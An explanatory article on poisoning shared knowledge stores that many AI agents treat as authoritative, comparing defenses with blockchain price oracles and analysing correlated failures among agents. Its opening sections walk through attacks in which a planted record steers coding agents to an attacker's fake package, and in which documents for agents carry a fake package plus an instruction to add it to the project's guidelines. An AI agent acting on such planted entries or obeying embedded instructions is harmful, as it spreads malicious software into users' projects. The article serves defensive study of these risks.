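# Poisoning a shared knowledge base that many AI agents treat as authoritative

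## What a shared knowledge store is and how false entries get in

Poisoning a shared knowledge store is an attack on AI agents that look up facts in a common collection of records. The attacker adds a false record or alters a true one, without changing the agents themselves. Agents that look up the fact afterwards may all act on the false version.

Suppose a company runs a hundred software agents that write and maintain code, and all of them look up information about code libraries in one database. Each agent looks up the current version of a library named identity-client. One false record gives the version as 99.0.1, with a download address that an attacker controls. The agents compare the listed version numbers, correctly pick the highest, and add the attacker's package to a hundred projects. This is a correlated failure, meaning errors that tend to happen together because they have a common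 cause.

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack on a working database of about 42 million entries. They added a record for the fake version, another for a fake successor named identity-client-v2, and a project that appeared to depend on both. Before the change, an agent reported the library's real version, but afterwards it reported 99.0.1 and recommended the successor. The attack did not require tampering with the official registry from which developers download packages.

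### The parts of the system

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program carries out the model's output and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. A tool call is an output that asks the program to run an outside function, such as a database search. A knowledge store is a collection of documents, records or graph entries that agents query for facts while they work. A fleet is a group of agents that use the same store, whether or not they talk to each other. Deference means acting on what the store returns without checking it elsewhere.

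Many stores hold text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a search step fetches for the question. The search usually runs on a vector index. An encoder turns each document into a list of numbers and does the same to the question, and a similarity score then picks out the closest documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, gives the process as a formula:

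y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D is the collection, R(q, D) is the evidence the search returns, P is the standing instructions, and F is the model that writes the answer y. An attacker who can change D can change y without changing the question, the instructions or the model.

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes (such as a package, a function or a project), labelled links between nodes, and properties of each node, such as a version number. Agents search it with exact, structured queries rather than by similarity. The Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, is an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. It defines the messages exchanged by a host application containing the model, a client inside that host, and a server that supplies the data or functions.

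### Why designers choose a single store

The most common argument for a shared store is that it saves agents from repeating work. *cq*, Mozilla.ai's proposal for a shared store of lessons for coding agents, describes agents that run into the same failure separately. Each reads files, writes code that does not work, triggers a failing build and starts again, partly because its training data is out of date. With a shared store, one agent learns the lesson and the others look it up. Developers save work too. Microsoft offers its Foundry IQ knowledge bases as reusable collections that serve several agents through one interface. Without them, according to a later announcement (Microsoft, 2026), a team must handle formats, permission models and retrieval logic for every data source.

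Agents that do related jobs should work from the same information, so that a sales agent and a billing agent looking up the same customer get the same answer. OpenAI promotes its Frontier platform as a way to achieve this, by giving agents from different vendors a common source of business context. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the company describing it as "a semantic layer for the enterprise that all AI coworkers can reference".

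A shared store is also easier to maintain. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists updatability and the possibility of tracing an answer to its source among the reasons for using RAG. A curator can correct an entry once, and every agent has the correction at its next query, with no retraining. An auditor has only one place to look. The companies' pages are product announcements and contain no measurements of these benefits, but the reasons are sound enough that splitting the store would have real drawbacks: repeated work, conflicting answers and old copies that nobody updates. However, a false entry spreads by the same mechanism as a correction.

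### From an event to an agent's action

A write path is any route for adding or changing content in the store, such as an editor's account, an import job or an agent's own notes. Attackers differ in which write paths they can reach. An outsider has no account and must either publish something that an import job will pick up or trick someone who has an account. A contributor can submit entries, subject to whatever review exists. An insider has credentials to write to the store directly. An upstream supplier controls a source that the store copies.

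In practice these categories overlap. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that agents commonly reach a graph database through one shared session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone who can log in to read can also write. A program on an employee's machine may also pick up saved credentials, giving an outsider who controls that program an insider's access.

The fact that version 4.2 of a library is the current release begins when the library's maintainers publish 4.2. Someone who controls the project could publish a malicious release instead, without any access to the store, and every later stage would report it accurately. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) gives a physical example from carbon markets, where landowners earn money for the carbon in their soil and the buyer cannot check the measurement independently. Moisture affects the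 sensors, so a landowner can shift the readings by drying the site, even though every sensor accurately reports what it measures.

The release next appears in a source, in this case the package registry's database. The registry's operator is the upstream supplier and can change the record at will. An intruder can also change it, either in the database or on the connection that carries the data. *SoK* (2021), a survey of blockchain oracles whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", identifies the same two points of attack for any database that programs read through an interface.

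An import job then copies the source into the store. It often cuts long documents into pieces and computes a vector for each, steps that Microsoft has automated in Foundry IQ. If the job reads open web pages, an outsider needs only a page that it will fetch. If it reads only the registry, the attacker needs access to the registry or the job's credentials. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) treats this intake as a separate boundary from the preprocessing and indexing that follow, because an attacker can reach those steps only through material the intake lets in. Of the 38 attacks in the paper's catalogue, 12 use document ingestion.

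In some stores, a person reviews entries before agents see them. Context Hub, an open-source store of programming documentation for coding agents, works this way. Contributors submit documents through the code-hosting site GitHub, a maintainer approves them, and agents fetch them on demand. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, a March 2026 audit by Mickey Shmueli, who develops the competing tool LAP, found no check on the contributor's identity, the document's content or the file's integrity at any step. To add a document, a contributor would need an account and one approval. Shmueli served the test documents from a local copy without submitting them, so the audit doesn't show whether a maintainer would have approved them.

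Mozilla.ai was more cautious with *cq exchange*, its hosted store. At launch, only its staff could add entries to the public section. But the company conceded that a store filled only by its staff cannot stay relevant, and it was already building a way for outsiders to contribute. Review also has to cover features that nobody thinks of as documents. LAP describes a flaw in Context7, a similar service, that the firm Noma Security disclosed in February 2026. A "custom rules" feature passed attackers' text to agents unfiltered until the developer fixed it that month.

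After curation, the fact is stored in the index or graph, where administrators, maintenance scripts and, if sessions are shared, any logged-in user can change it. An attacker can therefore alter an existing entry instead of adding one. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues edited an entry's properties so that a piece of code appeared to have safe input handling and a security team's approval, while the entry kept its genuine import history. Provenance, a checkable record of where an entry came from and who changed it, therefore has to cover every edit as well as the origin.

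A false text must rank high enough for the search to return it. An attacker can achieve this by wording the text like the expected questions, which requires no more access than inserting the text did. Tampering with the encoder is harder. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 deal mainly with poisoning before retrieval and only 5 with manipulating retrieval itself. Agents in a fleet will phrase their questions differently, so an attacker who wants to mislead all of them must anticipate questions that nobody has asked yet. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the attack papers cover attacks with such open-ended aims, a count that includes attempts to extract private data, but only 2 of 56 defence papers address them. Only 4 of the defence papers deal mainly with the store itself. Attacking retrieval is easier in a graph, because an exact query returns any record that matches.

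The model now reasons from the result, and the agent edits a dependency file and perhaps installs the package. The attacker needs no access to either stage and relies on the agent trusting the result. Only people on the defender's side can still change the outcome, such as an engineer who must approve the installation or a developer who makes the agent check version numbers against the registry.

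Sometimes an agent also writes to the store. In Mozilla.ai's design, agents propose what they have learned and other agents confirm it, and entries with more confirmations carry more weight. Anyone who can mislead one agent may therefore be able to add a false entry that the whole fleet reads. Agents that read a false version number in the store can also confirm it there, which adds weight to the entry even though they are not independent sources. Independent sources do not copy each other, and no single write path can change them all. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes poisoning through shared vector databases among the threats for which existing security frameworks offer few countermeasures.

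According to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, a structured store is vulnerable when agents query it, write access is loose, entries lack provenance, agents take results as true, and nobody compares the store with the authoritative source. Four of these five conditions concern how the database is administered, and only the agents' trust in query results concerns the model.

### False data, hidden instructions and honest mistakes

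A poisoned entry is a false item that someone has added to the store, or altered there, to change what agents conclude or do. Prompt injection instead uses text that instructs the model to do something its operator did not ask for, such as forwarding a private file. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive in a fetched document rather than in the user's message.

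The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists knowledge base poisoning as one technique of indirect prompt injection, since both depend on control over material that the model reads while it works. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues treat the two as separate because their false records contain no instructions. Their division is more useful to a defender because the two attacks need different defenses. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends strictly separating instructions from retrieved content, which is sensible against hidden commands, but a false record that gives the current version as 99.0.1 contains no command to separate. An attacker can also combine false information with instructions. Shmueli's test documents put a fake package in the installation steps and code examples, and also included an instruction for the agent to add it to the project's standing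 guidelines.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. The effect ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. NIST describes one method, in which the attacker buys some of the web domains on a dataset's list of addresses and replaces their content. Removing the influence of bad examples exactly requires retraining the model, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. In a shared knowledge store, a curator can delete a poisoned entry with one edit once somebody notices it, but the files and notes that agents wrote in the meantime remain.

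Many false entries are accidental. A person mistypes a number, or a record for version 4.2 becomes outdated when version 4.3 comes out. An agent that defers to the store makes the same mistake whether the entry is accidental or planted, but an attacker can choose which fact to falsify, when to do it and how to word it. Measures against outdated entries help only partly. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to attach a freshness hint to several kinds of result, including documents that a client reads, so that the client knows how long it may reuse a saved copy. The hint doesn't show whether the content is true, and a long reuse period could keep a false answer in use after the curator has deleted the original. Experimenters measure the effect of a deliberate falsehood with the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions on which the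 system gives the attacker's answer. The rate means little without a baseline, because the system may get some of those questions wrong even without an attack.

### The comparison with price oracles

Blockchains ran into a similar problem earlier. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. All the computers must compute the same result from the same input, so a contract cannot fetch a price from a website, which might give each computer a different answer. Instead, a service called a price oracle supplies contracts with outside facts, usually prices. Like agents that defer to a knowledge store, contracts consistently treat the data they receive as true, as *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) notes, and one false report can mislead every contract that reads it. The data also takes a similar route, from ground truth through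 a data source and a feeder to the program. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* distinguishes an oracle that reports inaccurate data from one that correctly reports prices in a manipulated market. A poisoned entry differs in much the same way from an accurate entry about a malicious release. (Chainlink sells oracle services, and the distinction clears it of blame in the second case.) The remedies are less alike. Many parties can observe a price, so an oracle can combine their reports, but a store may hold a company's notes on its own code, which only one author is competent to write. An oracle's report is also hard to alter once it is final on the blockchain, and it leaves a public record for disputes, while an ordinary database may keep no trace of an edit. On the other hand, a contract can apply only the checks that its programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent can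 query a second source if its developer has given it one.

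## How blockchain price oracles combine reports and make lying costly

According to *SoK*, the earliest price oracles relied on a single feeder, the party that carries data from a source to the blockchain. Anyone who bribed or hacked that feeder could set the price. Later designs collect reports from many feeders, so a few false reports have little effect. Many of these designs also make feeders lose money if they lie.

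### How Chainlink's nodes agree on a price

Chainlink is the largest provider. It accounted for 68% of the value that depended on oracles in May 2025, according to *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each of its price feeds has a fixed group of computers, called nodes, that look up the price separately. Chainlink chooses who runs them. The feed for the dollar price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has 31 nodes.

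Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2021), in *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol*, specify how the nodes reach a common figure. They assume n nodes, of which at most f are faulty, with f less than a third of n. A faulty node may do anything, including lie in concert with other faulty nodes. With 31 nodes, f is 10. One node at a time acts as leader, and a round goes like this:

1. The leader asks every node for an observation.
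2. Each node reads the price from its own data source, signs the figure and sends it to the leader. The signature prevents the leader from altering the figure.
3. When the leader has 2f + 1 valid observations (21 of 31), it waits a little longer so that slower nodes can still contribute and earn their fee.
4. The leader sorts the observations by size and sends the signed list to all the nodes.
5. Each node checks the signatures and decides whether an update is due. It is due if the median has moved by more than a set fraction since the last published price, or if a set time has passed. For ether, Zhai and colleagues give these limits as 0.5% and one hour. If an update is due, the node signs the list.
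6. Once more than f nodes have signed, at least one honest node must be among them. The leader circulates the signed report, and a few randomly selected nodes send it to a contract on the blockchain.
7. The contract checks the signatures and stores the median, which other contracts can then read.

If a leader is too slow, the nodes switch to another. Almost all of this happens off the blockchain, where messages cost next to nothing, and the operators pay a transaction fee only for the final report. The update limits also save fees, but they can leave the published price almost half a percent out of date for up to an hour.

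The contract has an owner who can add and remove nodes. Breidenbach and colleagues do not specify who the owner should be, but they suggest requiring several independent signatures or a waiting period before a change takes effect. Without such limits, a thief with the owner's key could replace all 31 nodes and control what the oracle reports. Neither the honesty of the original operators nor the use of a median would prevent this.

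### Why a few false reports cannot move the median far

Suppose seven nodes report prices of 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 5000 and 5000. The mean is about 1500, but the median, the fourth figure in order, is 101. If the node that reported 102 also switches to 5000, the median is still 101. But an attacker who controls four of the seven nodes can set the median to any price.

Suppose at most f of 2f + 1 reporters lie. When their reports are sorted, the median has f reports above it and f below. If the median were higher than every honest report, then it and the f reports above it would all be false, which would require f + 1 liars. The same reasoning applies from below, so the median falls between the lowest and the highest honest report.

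In the records of one Chainlink round, Zhai and colleagues found two nodes that reported an ether price of about $27 billion while the others reported between $3,861 and $3,892. The mean would have been about $1.7 billion, but the median stayed within the others' range. The public record doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or malice.

A median of seven reports can withstand three false ones, but the protocol tolerates only two faulty nodes out of seven because the leader may proceed with five observations. Suppose three nodes lie and one of them is the leader. The leader can build a list from the three false reports and two honest ones, and the liars' three signatures are enough to approve it. The liars can therefore choose the price.

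Another weakness is that honest reports can differ widely when a market is moving fast. Zhai and colleagues examined 72,711 past rounds of the ether feed. In the most extreme round, reports ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a spread of 13.13% of the price. They then simulated ten colluding nodes that all reported a very high or a very low price. The expected error reached 3.57% in the worst round with an honest leader, and 8.47% when the leader was also corrupt and dropped inconvenient honest reports.

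Errors of this size would be rare. In about nine rounds out of ten, ten colluding nodes with a corrupt leader could have raised the price by less than half a percent on average, which is within the change that Chainlink tolerates between updates. The study is a simulation on historical data and doesn't show that any operator has done this. One proposed remedy is to use more nodes for each liar the system must withstand. In simulations, using either 5f + 1 or 6f + 1 nodes to withstand f liars, instead of 3f + 1, reduced the largest expected error. With 6f + 1, a group of 31 would be safe against only five liars. Withstanding ten would take 61 nodes, and someone has to pay each node.

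### Averages over time

Some oracles read the price from a market on the blockchain itself. Many of these markets are automated market makers, contracts that hold a pool of two currencies and compute the exchange rate from the amounts in the pool. A large purchase moves the rate at once, and the buyer can reverse the purchase moments later. Another 2021 survey titled *SoK*, on decentralized finance, puts the cost of manipulating this momentary price at close to zero.

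A time-weighted average price makes manipulating the price more expensive. Uniswap, a large automated market maker, lets contracts use the average over several blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. Suppose the true price is 100 and the contract averages ten blocks. An attacker who doubles the price for one block raises the average to only 110. To raise the average to 200, the attacker must keep the price doubled for all ten blocks, while other traders sell at the inflated price at the attacker's expense.

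The method therefore relies on a market with plenty of money in it and traders who quickly exploit a wrong price. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra with working out how the protection depends on market depth and the cost of moving the price. The drawback is that the average lags behind real price changes. If the true price halves to 50, the ten-block average after one block is still 95, and a contract that lends against the asset will value it far too highly.

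A false entry in a knowledge store carries no similar cost. Nobody trades against the claim that the current version of a library is 99.0.1, so leaving the claim in place for ten days costs the attacker no more than leaving it for one. A waiting period before agents may use a new entry gives reviewers time to check it, but this helps only if they catch the false entries.

### Deposits and penalties

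Staking requires a node's operator to put down a deposit. If the node reports something false, the system confiscates some or all of the deposit, which is known as slashing. Blockchains also use deposits to keep their own record-keepers honest. This is easier because, as Chainlink explained in its second white paper (2021), any computer can check whether a block of transactions follows the rules, whereas the correctness of a price depends on facts outside the blockchain.

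The designer needs a way to decide which reports are false. One option is to penalise any node whose report is too far from the median. According to the oracle survey *SoK*, a generous margin lets moderate lies go unpunished, while a narrow one penalises honest nodes that are slow or that report on a volatile market. The rule also rewards copying, since a node that repeats another's figure avoids the work of looking it up and can't be an outlier. Designers can prevent this with a commitment scheme, in which each node submits a sealed report and the nodes reveal the contents only when all the sealed reports are in.

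In an ordinary staking system with n nodes that each deposit d dollars, an attacker has to bribe each node with slightly more than d, or about dn in total. Chainlink's white paper proposed raising this amount by letting any node act as a watchdog and report that the published figure is wrong. A slower, more reliable second group then decides, and if the watchdog is right, it receives the deposits of all the nodes that lied. Falsifying the median takes a majority of the nodes, so the reward exceeds dn/2. Each node can claim this reward if the nodes ahead of it stay silent, so the attacker has to offer every node more than dn/2, or more than dn²/2 in total. With 31 nodes and deposits of $10,000, the total bribe rises from about $310,000 to more than $4.8 million.

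The design was preliminary, and its security depends on the second group, which the white paper assumes to be incorruptible. *SoK* points out that if such a reference can supply the correct answer, the system could use it directly and do without the oracle, unless consulting it every time is too expensive. An agent can easily check software versions against the package registry, but there may be no second authority for a company's notes on its own code, and then nobody can establish that a contributor deserves to lose a deposit.

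Staking has a cost even when everyone is honest, because operators can't use the deposited money elsewhere. Chainlink's white paper counts expected future fees as an additional, implicit deposit, since an operator caught cheating loses its customers. A contributor's reputation could work the same way for a knowledge store. However, the white paper models an attacker who bribes operators, whereas one who steals an editor's password risks only the editor's deposit and reputation.

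### Disputes and votes

An optimistic oracle accepts an answer unless somebody objects. UMA runs the best-known one, and the prediction market Polymarket uses it to settle bets on questions such as who won an election. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, and anyone can dispute it during a fixed window. On Polymarket's newer contracts, a first dispute usually cancels the round and starts a new one. A dispute in the new round can send the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token.

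Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed this process from the blockchain's records through November 2025. Among 159,447 proposals there were 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Most questions therefore never need a vote, which makes the system cheap to run. When a question was disputed in a later round, the median time from that dispute to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the contract version.

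From September to November 2025, more than 99.7% of first proposals on the newest contracts matched the final answer. Nechepurenko cautions against reading this as near-perfect accuracy. An undisputed proposal becomes the final answer automatically, so a false one that nobody noticed would also count as a match. Successful challenges were therefore rare, which could mean either that the proposals were good or that few people were checking.

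The optimistic design depends on someone watching each question, knowing the right answer and having the money to post a bond before the window closes. In November 2025, a single address made 45% of the proposals on the newest contracts, and five addresses made 71%. One operator may control several addresses, so the true concentration could be higher. The newest contracts also allow a request to be limited to approved proposers. A store of facts for agents would need watchers too, and few people have a reason to check the version number of an obscure library. The agents would also have to wait for the window to close before acting, which is a problem if an entry describes an urgent security fix.

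*SoK* describes how disputes escalate in Augur, another prediction market. Objectors stake tokens on a different outcome in rounds, first within 24 hours and then within seven days. If the total stake exceeds 2.5% of all tokens in existence, a 60-day period begins in which every holder has to take a side.

Voting by token holders depends on no attacker being able to buy or bribe a majority, and on voters wanting to find the truth. But a voter who is rewarded for siding with the majority has a reason to predict how others will vote. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* therefore describes the result as truth that the oracle creates by consensus, which may differ from the facts.

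An attacker can exploit this with an offer called the p-plus-epsilon attack, which Chainlink's white paper explains. Suppose each voter earns $10 for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker credibly promises $11 to anyone who votes "false" if the majority votes "true". Voting "false" now earns $11 rather than $10 if the majority votes "true", and $10 rather than nothing if the majority votes "false". Everybody therefore votes "false", and the attacker pays nothing. In practice, some voters would refuse the offer because they are honest or because they hold tokens that would lose value if the oracle failed. Still, an attack can cost much less than the bribes the attacker promises.

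### Proof that data came from a given website

None of these methods shows where a report came from. A node could make up a price and claim to have read it on an exchange's website. The simplest remedy is for websites to sign their data, but that requires every website to cooperate.

Ordinary web encryption assures a node that a reply came from the website and wasn't altered on the way, but the node can't prove this to anyone else. Both ends of the connection hold the same secret keys, so the node could have written the reply itself. *SoK* describes three systems that deal with this. TLSNotary and DECO bring in another party to vouch for the reply, so users have to trust that this party isn't colluding with the node. In DECO, the other party holds part of the key until the node has committed to what the website sent, which prevents the node from forging it. Town Crier instead fetches the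 page inside a protected area of a processor chip, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A proof of origin would have helped in the experiment with the library identity-client, because Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues never touched the official registry and so could not have proved that version 99.0.1 came from it. Such a proof would not help if the registry itself listed a malicious release. An attacker can also get a genuine proof for a page on their own website, so somebody has to decide in advance which websites count as authorities on which facts.

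### When an attack pays

*SoK* compares the cost of corruption (what an attacker must spend to make the oracle report a falsehood) with the profit from corruption (what the attacker gains). An attack is worthwhile for an attacker who wants money if the profit exceeds the cost.

The same comparison shows why a shared knowledge store is an attractive target. If N agents defer to the store and the attacker gains an average of v from each, the total gain is Nv. The cost C of corrupting one write path, for instance by stealing an editor's password, is the same whether ten agents read the store or ten thousand. The attack is therefore profitable when Nv is greater than C, that is, when more than C/v agents defer to the store. The table illustrates this reference's own calculation with invented figures, a gain of $200 per agent and a cost of $20,000.

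| Agents that defer to the store | Attacker's total gain | Cost of one write path | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 | −$18,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,980,000 |

An attacker who has to deceive each agent separately, at $500 apiece, loses $300 on every agent, so a larger fleet increases the total loss. With a shared store, attacking the same agents becomes profitable once there are more than 100 of them, even though no individual agent is easier to fool.

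If the agents act only when two independent sources agree, and each source costs $20,000 to corrupt, the attacker needs $40,000 and the break-even point rises from 100 agents to 200. This helps, but a fleet can grow tenfold much more easily than its owner can find ten times as many independent sources. Quick detection may help more. If 50 agents a day look up the false entry and a curator deletes it after two days, an attacker who has to corrupt only one source reaches 100 agents and just breaks even, however large the fleet is.

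A time-weighted price has some built-in protection because moving a market costs more when there is more money in it. A database record lacks this protection, since editing it is no harder when more depends on it. Price feeds from a group of nodes fall in between, because their operators can raise the deposits as more contracts come to rely on the feeds.

Small gains can also add up across many users of one feed. The Ethereum Name Service, which rents out names on the blockchain, sets its fees in dollars and uses Chainlink's price to convert them to ether. Zhai and colleagues simulated corrupt nodes that lowered the reported ether price in every round underlying 4,465,424 past charges. If the leader had been corrupt each time, customers would have overpaid by about $3.3 million in total, or roughly 74 cents per charge, a discrepancy few of them would investigate. The assumption that the leader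 is always corrupt is unrealistic, and Zhai and colleagues present the result as an upper estimate.

The model leaves out a good deal. Many agents in a fleet will never look up the poisoned entry, and some will look it up without acting on it, so N should count only those that do both. The gain per agent may also fall as the attack spreads, for example if the attacker is selling stolen passwords and the growing supply lowers their price. *SoK* warns that nobody can fully count the profit from corruption, because some of it may arise outside the system. For example, an attacker could bet against the shares of a company whose agents are about to fail. According to the survey, UMA has the data's users estimate the possible profit and sets deposits accordingly. But the operator of a public knowledge store often doesn't know how many agents read it, let alone what they do with the answers. The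 model also doesn't account for saboteurs, who don't need to make a profit.

### From prices to factual claims

Since its second version, Chainlink's protocol has let developers supply their own rule for combining data other than prices, according to *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025). The nodes must all get the same result when they apply the rule to the same reports, and the limit of fewer than a third faulty nodes still applies.

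Text is harder to combine than numbers. In Chainlink's *SDK Reference* (2026), a manual for developers, the median function accepts only numbers and dates. A text counts as agreed only if a large enough majority of nodes return exactly the same one. The formula in the 2025 protocol paper sets that majority at 21 in a group of 31. Developers can also apply a separate rule to each field of a record, such as taking the median of an amount and requiring an identical name for its source.

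A median works because numbers have an order. False reports can be too high or too low, and the honest ones stay in the middle. Claims like "identity-client is still maintained" and "identity-client-v2 has replaced it" have no order, so they have no median. The usual substitute is the mode, the most common answer, but counting answers requires knowing which ones are the same. Three honest nodes might report the current version as "4.2", "v4.2" and "4.2.0". A program that compares the exact text would count these as three different answers, and two liars who both write "99.0.1" would win the vote.

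A developer can fix this for version numbers by prescribing a format, but longer statements are more difficult. "Safe for production use" and "passed security review" may or may not mean the same thing, and a person or a language model has to decide before anyone can count votes. Anyone who can influence that decision can influence the outcome without submitting a false report. The wording of the question matters just as much. Polymarket's questions usually have a yes-or-no answer, yet Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications that the questions' creators published on the blockchain. Most came after the request to the oracle had been made but before anyone had proposed an answer.

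Some newer oracles use language models to produce the answers. Somnia, a blockchain network that can run a model on several computers at once, recommends a majority vote if the model's randomness is switched off, because the computers will then give identical outputs. If the outputs vary, the application has to reconcile them itself. The majority vote guards against a computer that tampers with the output, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is true, since copies of one model with the same input and settings will all make the same mistake. Nechepurenko also mentions proposals in which an AI system settles the easy questions and passes the difficult ones to people. The system has to recognise which questions are difficult, and a well-made false entry may look like an easy one.

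Many reports that seem separate may also come from one source. Chainlink's *Consensus Computing in CRE* (2025) describes how every node makes the same request independently before the network agrees on a result. In the *SDK Reference*'s sample code, all the nodes fetch data from one address. If an attacker changes the data at that address, 31 honest nodes will report the false figure, sign it and agree on it unanimously. A commitment scheme doesn't help, because it stops the nodes from copying each other but not from reading the same source.

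The same applies to an agent that consults seven web pages about identity-client and accepts the most common answer. An attacker has to change four of the pages to be sure of a majority if they are independent, but a single edit to a database is enough if four of them copy their version number from it. The agent can't tell these cases apart by counting, because it sees four matching pages in both.

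One way to look for a common cause is to use sources that react to it differently. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* applies this idea to the carbon market, where a landowner can dry out a site to shift sensor readings. The scheme pays reporters for how well their reports predict their peers' reports, which can make honesty worthwhile even if nobody knows the true value. On its own, this would reward honest reporters for agreeing on the manipulated reading. The proposal therefore combines several types of sensor. Drying the soil shifts each type's readings by a different amount, and this pattern reveals the manipulation. If drying shifted all the readings equally, they would look the same as readings from soil that contained more carbon.

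## Why agents that share a source fail together

An operator can guard against mistakes by putting the same question to several agents and taking the majority answer. The mathematical case for this comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%.

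Agents can violate the independence assumption without communicating. Jurors who vote in secret don't influence each other, but anything that affects several of them will still make their errors correlate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If they all heard the same convincing liar, they will probably all be wrong. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in a courtroom. The jurors see the same evidence rather than the crime itself, so adding jurors can't make up for misleading evidence.

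A fleet that defers to one store is an extreme case. Suppose the store is wrong about a fact with probability q and every agent repeats what it returns. When the entry is wrong, all the votes are wrong, so

P(majority right) ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

If the store is wrong 1% of the time, a vote among agents that rely on it can't be right more than 99% of the time, however many agents vote. The encyclopedia gives a more general theorem for voters who share evidence. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence points towards the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

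A majority vote can be more accurate than the agents' shared source, but only if enough agents check elsewhere. Suppose 101 agents vote on whether a false entry is true. Each has a 40% chance of checking a reliable independent source, and those that don't check repeat the entry. The majority is right only about 2% of the time. If the chance of checking rises to 60%, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

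### Correlation and the effective number of agents

Most fleets fall somewhere between complete independence and complete deference. The correlation r between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. Suppose N agents each fail with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation. The expected number of failures is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

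Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance for independent agents. The part in brackets comes from the pairs, because each agent's errors move with those of N − 1 others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits this result to work on voting by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). Dividing N by the part in brackets gives the effective number of independent agents:

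N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

With 100 agents and a correlation r of 0.5, the effective number of independent agents is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding another 900 agents barely changes it, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If each agent fails 5% of the time, the expected number of failures among the original 100 is five with or without the correlation, but the correlation raises the standard deviation from about 2 to about 15.

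*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of shared failure. With probability r, all the agents share one outcome, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. In an example with a hundred agents, they share an outcome half the time and 5% of the shared outcomes are failures, so all hundred fail together 2.5% of the time. If the agents were always independent, this would almost never happen.

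The effective number describes only the variance. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that when errors are concentrated in one group of voters, majority decisions can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls.

### The trade-off when mistakes are accidental

Suppose an operator can give a hundred agents either one carefully maintained store that is wrong 1% of the time or separate, independent sources that are each wrong 5% of the time. The table compares the results when every agent looks up the same fact.

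| | One shared store, wrong 1% of the time | Independent sources, each wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of no failures | 99% | 0.6% |
| Chance of 20 or more failures | 1% | About 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1% | Practically zero |

If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the shared store is five times better. Damage might be proportional when agents draft separate reports for people who correct them. But if the agents back each other up, for example by running duplicate servers for one hospital, a simultaneous failure does far more damage than the same number of failures spread over a year. The two options are equally good when losing all hundred agents at once is five times as bad as a hundred separate failures.

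Sharing a source can also lead to worse results when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though their combined hires would be better if neither used it.

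The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. Under the theorem's conditions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than that ranking's second choice.

The losses in the paper's examples are modest. In one, the combined value of the hires fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a standard model of ranking in which sharing makes no difference, and a case in which it helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to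 overall welfare there.

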